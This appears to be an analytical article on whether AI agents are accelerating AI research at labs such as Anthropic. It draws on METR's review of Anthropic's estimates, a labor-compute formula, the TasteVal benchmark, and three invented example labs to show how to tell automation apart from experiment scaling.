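METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures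 from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. That is consistent with Anthropic's public statement in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2."

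The private version of Anthropic's August report was less definite. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that its central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still called a value above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

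Mowshowitz writes that Ryan Greenblatt, who researches AI safety, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial one. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from its report that Anthropic had already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from settling these differences, and the missing evidence might not settle them either. METR writes that much of it had multiple plausible interpretations and left researchers at both organizations quite uncertain. The redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would be useful for studying the staff share because a shortage of experiment compute would be an obvious bottleneck. METR's public conclusion is that it found no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration over the next year.

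### Whether labor or experiments caused the acceleration

METR's published estimate measures the speed of progress and doesn't break down spending. A lab could double its speed by adding agents, running more experiments, or both. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. That seems to rule out one form of experiment scaling, training bigger models, but not faster growth in the compute used to test ideas.

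Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this second kind of growth was important. If agents make researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the lab has a strong incentive to buy more compute to match. Taking this into account, he reduces AI's part of the acceleration from 80 percent to less than half. He uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

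software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research and development compute)^0.45,

where labor includes both people and agents, and compute means the chips that run the tests.

The table uses the formula to show how each way of doubling speed would change the example lab's staff share. It assumes that pay is fixed at $300 million and that agents cost a tenth of what people would charge. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

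| How the lab doubles its speed | Agents | Experiments | Staff share | Agent-inclusive labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times the labor | 76 | 700 | 28% | 35% |
| Twice the labor and twice the experiments | 30 | 1,400 | 17% | 19% |
| 4.7 times the experiments | 0 | 3,270 | 8% | 8% |

The lab that relies most on agents has the highest staff share of the three. If a lab's progress doubles while its staff share hardly falls and its payroll stays the same, agents are a more plausible cause than experiments. The exponents are assumptions, and the formula sets the elasticity of substitution at exactly 1, so the precise percentages don't mean much. (Tadepalli says that his main conclusion doesn't depend on the equation.)

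The table doesn't apply directly to Anthropic. The company's total pay rose about three and a half times between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, partly because of stock awards, and it hasn't published its research pay separately.

In the middle row, the extra compute contributes 45 percent of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale. Someone asking how fast Anthropic would be moving without AI might credit AI with this part too, since the lab bought the chips to keep up with its agents. But for someone asking who does the research, Tadepalli's separation is right, because running more tests doesn't transfer any work from people to agents.

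### Progress per unit of experiment compute

The same formula suggests an indicator, progress per unit of experiment compute, that moves in opposite directions for the two causes. If labor doubles and experiments stay the same, both progress and this ratio rise by 46 percent. If experiments double and labor stays the same, progress rises by only 37 percent, so the ratio falls by about a third.

To calculate it, a lab needs a measure of progress and the experiment compute from its workload log. The measure of progress could be Metric 5 in the list by Chan and colleagues, which tracks how much less compute a model needs each year to reach a given score. They expect large and sustained gains in this efficiency if automation speeds up the discovery of better algorithms and data. However, the indicator isn't specific to agents. It also rises when people find a way to test ideas on small models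 with less compute, and falls when the easy ideas run out.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides some direct evidence that agents can get more out of experiments. It tests how well models choose experiments and interpret the results, which Jaffe and Sherburn call experimental research taste. The benchmark has eight tasks in AI research, including selecting training data and modeling human preferences. To keep coding skill out of the result, they split the work between two agents. The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes experiments at a high level. The Coder, always Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports back. The Researcher then designs the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until the Researcher has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

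Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each was first paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the relevant field. The experts then worked under the same budgets with the same Coder, and couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The baseline for each task was the best human attempt, so it is fairly demanding.

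The comparison measures how much chip time human experts and models need to reach the same score. If an expert needed 40 hours to reach their final score and a model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the human experts. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

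If every experiment at the example lab became 2.3 times as efficient, the lab could get the same results for $304 million instead of $700 million. Its staff share would rise from 30 to about 50 percent, or to between 33 and 65 percent across the confidence interval. A falling staff share is the usual sign of automation, but here the share would rise even though agents had taken over an important part of research. If agents also replaced a third of the payroll at a thirtieth of the cost, the share would still rise, to 39 percent.

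The effect at a real lab would probably be smaller. Better experimental design doesn't make the final training run cheaper, and TasteVal's tasks have quick feedback and easily checked results. The multiplier applies to experiments run one after another on the same chip, while a lab runs many at once. The models have quickly become better at reaching an expert's result cheaply, but not at getting far beyond it. Jaffe and Sherburn found no acceleration in the models' final scores, which have doubled only every 14.6 months.

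The compute budget also leaves out the Researcher's own tokens. At $2 an hour, 40 hours on an H100 cost $80, so a multiplier of 2.3 saves about $45, which may well be less than the cost of the inference needed to achieve it. For $40,000 of training runs, the same multiplier would save about $22,600. Agents are therefore most likely to reduce research compute when experiments are expensive.

A lab may also spend the savings. More efficient experiments have the same effect as cheaper ones, so how the lab divides its spending depends on the elasticity of substitution between staff and experiments. The example lab's staff share would rise to 39 percent with an elasticity of 0.5, but fall to 16 percent with an elasticity of 2 because the lab would run so many more experiments.

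### Diagnosing three labs

The table shows what to expect if each cause acts alone. Automation means that agents take over some of the staff's tasks. Experiment scaling means that the same people run more or larger experiments. Higher pay means that the same people do the same work for more money.

| Indicator | Automation | Experiment scaling | Higher researcher pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff share | Usually falls, but can rise if agents save experiment compute | Falls | Rises |
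| Agent-inclusive labor share | Rises if the staff stay, can fall if cheap agents replace them | Falls | Rises |
| Agents' part of research compute | Rises | Falls | No change |
| Number of researchers | Falls, or rises if agents make them more valuable | No change | No change |
| Researchers' time | Less coding, more review and planning | Little change | No change |
| Last year's tasks that agents complete | Rises | No change | No change |
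| Progress per unit of experiment compute | Rises | Usually falls | No change |

Alder, Birch and Cedar are invented labs that had identical figures last year. The staff share has since fallen from 30 to 20 percent at all three, and the price of chip time hasn't changed. Spending is in millions of dollars.

| | All three, last year | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research pay | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
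| Agent inference | 10 | 200 | 15 | 200 |
| Experiment compute | 690 | 1,000 | 1,185 | 1,000 |
| Staff share | 30% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Agent-inclusive labor share | 31% | 33% | 21% | 33% |
| Researchers | 600 | 600 | 600 | 500 |
| Researchers' time spent coding | 50% | 20% | 48% | 35% |
| Last year's tasks that agents complete | 5% | 45% | 7% | Not tested |
| Progress per unit of experiment compute | 100 | 120 | 75 | 90 |

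Alder has automated a good deal of its research. Agents can complete nearly half of last year's tasks, and its researchers have largely stopped writing code. The rise in progress per unit of experiment compute is only weak evidence of this automation. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so a 20 percent difference could easily be measurement error.

Even at Alder, growth in spending on experiments lowered the staff share slightly more than growth in spending on agents did. The share would have fallen to 25 percent if spending on agents alone had grown, and to 23 percent if spending on experiments alone had grown. Alder did automate its research, but automation explains only part of the fall.

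Birch has scaled up its experiments. Its researchers spend their time much as they did before, agents complete only slightly more of last year's tasks, and each unit of experiment compute yields less progress. The small increase in agent inference hardly affects either share.

Cedar has the same spending as Alder, but its other figures fit two explanations. In one, agents took over the work of the 100 researchers who left, along with much of the remaining staff's coding. Progress per unit of experiment compute fell anyway because Cedar's models grew and each useful experiment now needs more chips. In the other, a competitor hired those 100 researchers. Cedar raised average pay from $500,000 to $600,000 to keep the rest, who now spend less time coding because they review large amounts of agent output that the lab rarely uses.

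Cedar's staff share would also have fallen further without the raises. At last year's salaries, 500 researchers would have cost $250 million, and the share would have been 17 percent. Since agents can make researchers more valuable, the raises aren't evidence for one account over the other.

Cedar could learn more by giving its agents a random sample of last year's tasks and having people check the results without knowing who did the work. If agents completed 40 percent of the tasks, the first account would be much more likely. If they completed 8 percent, most of the $200 million probably went to work that Cedar's researchers never used to do, or to work that failed.
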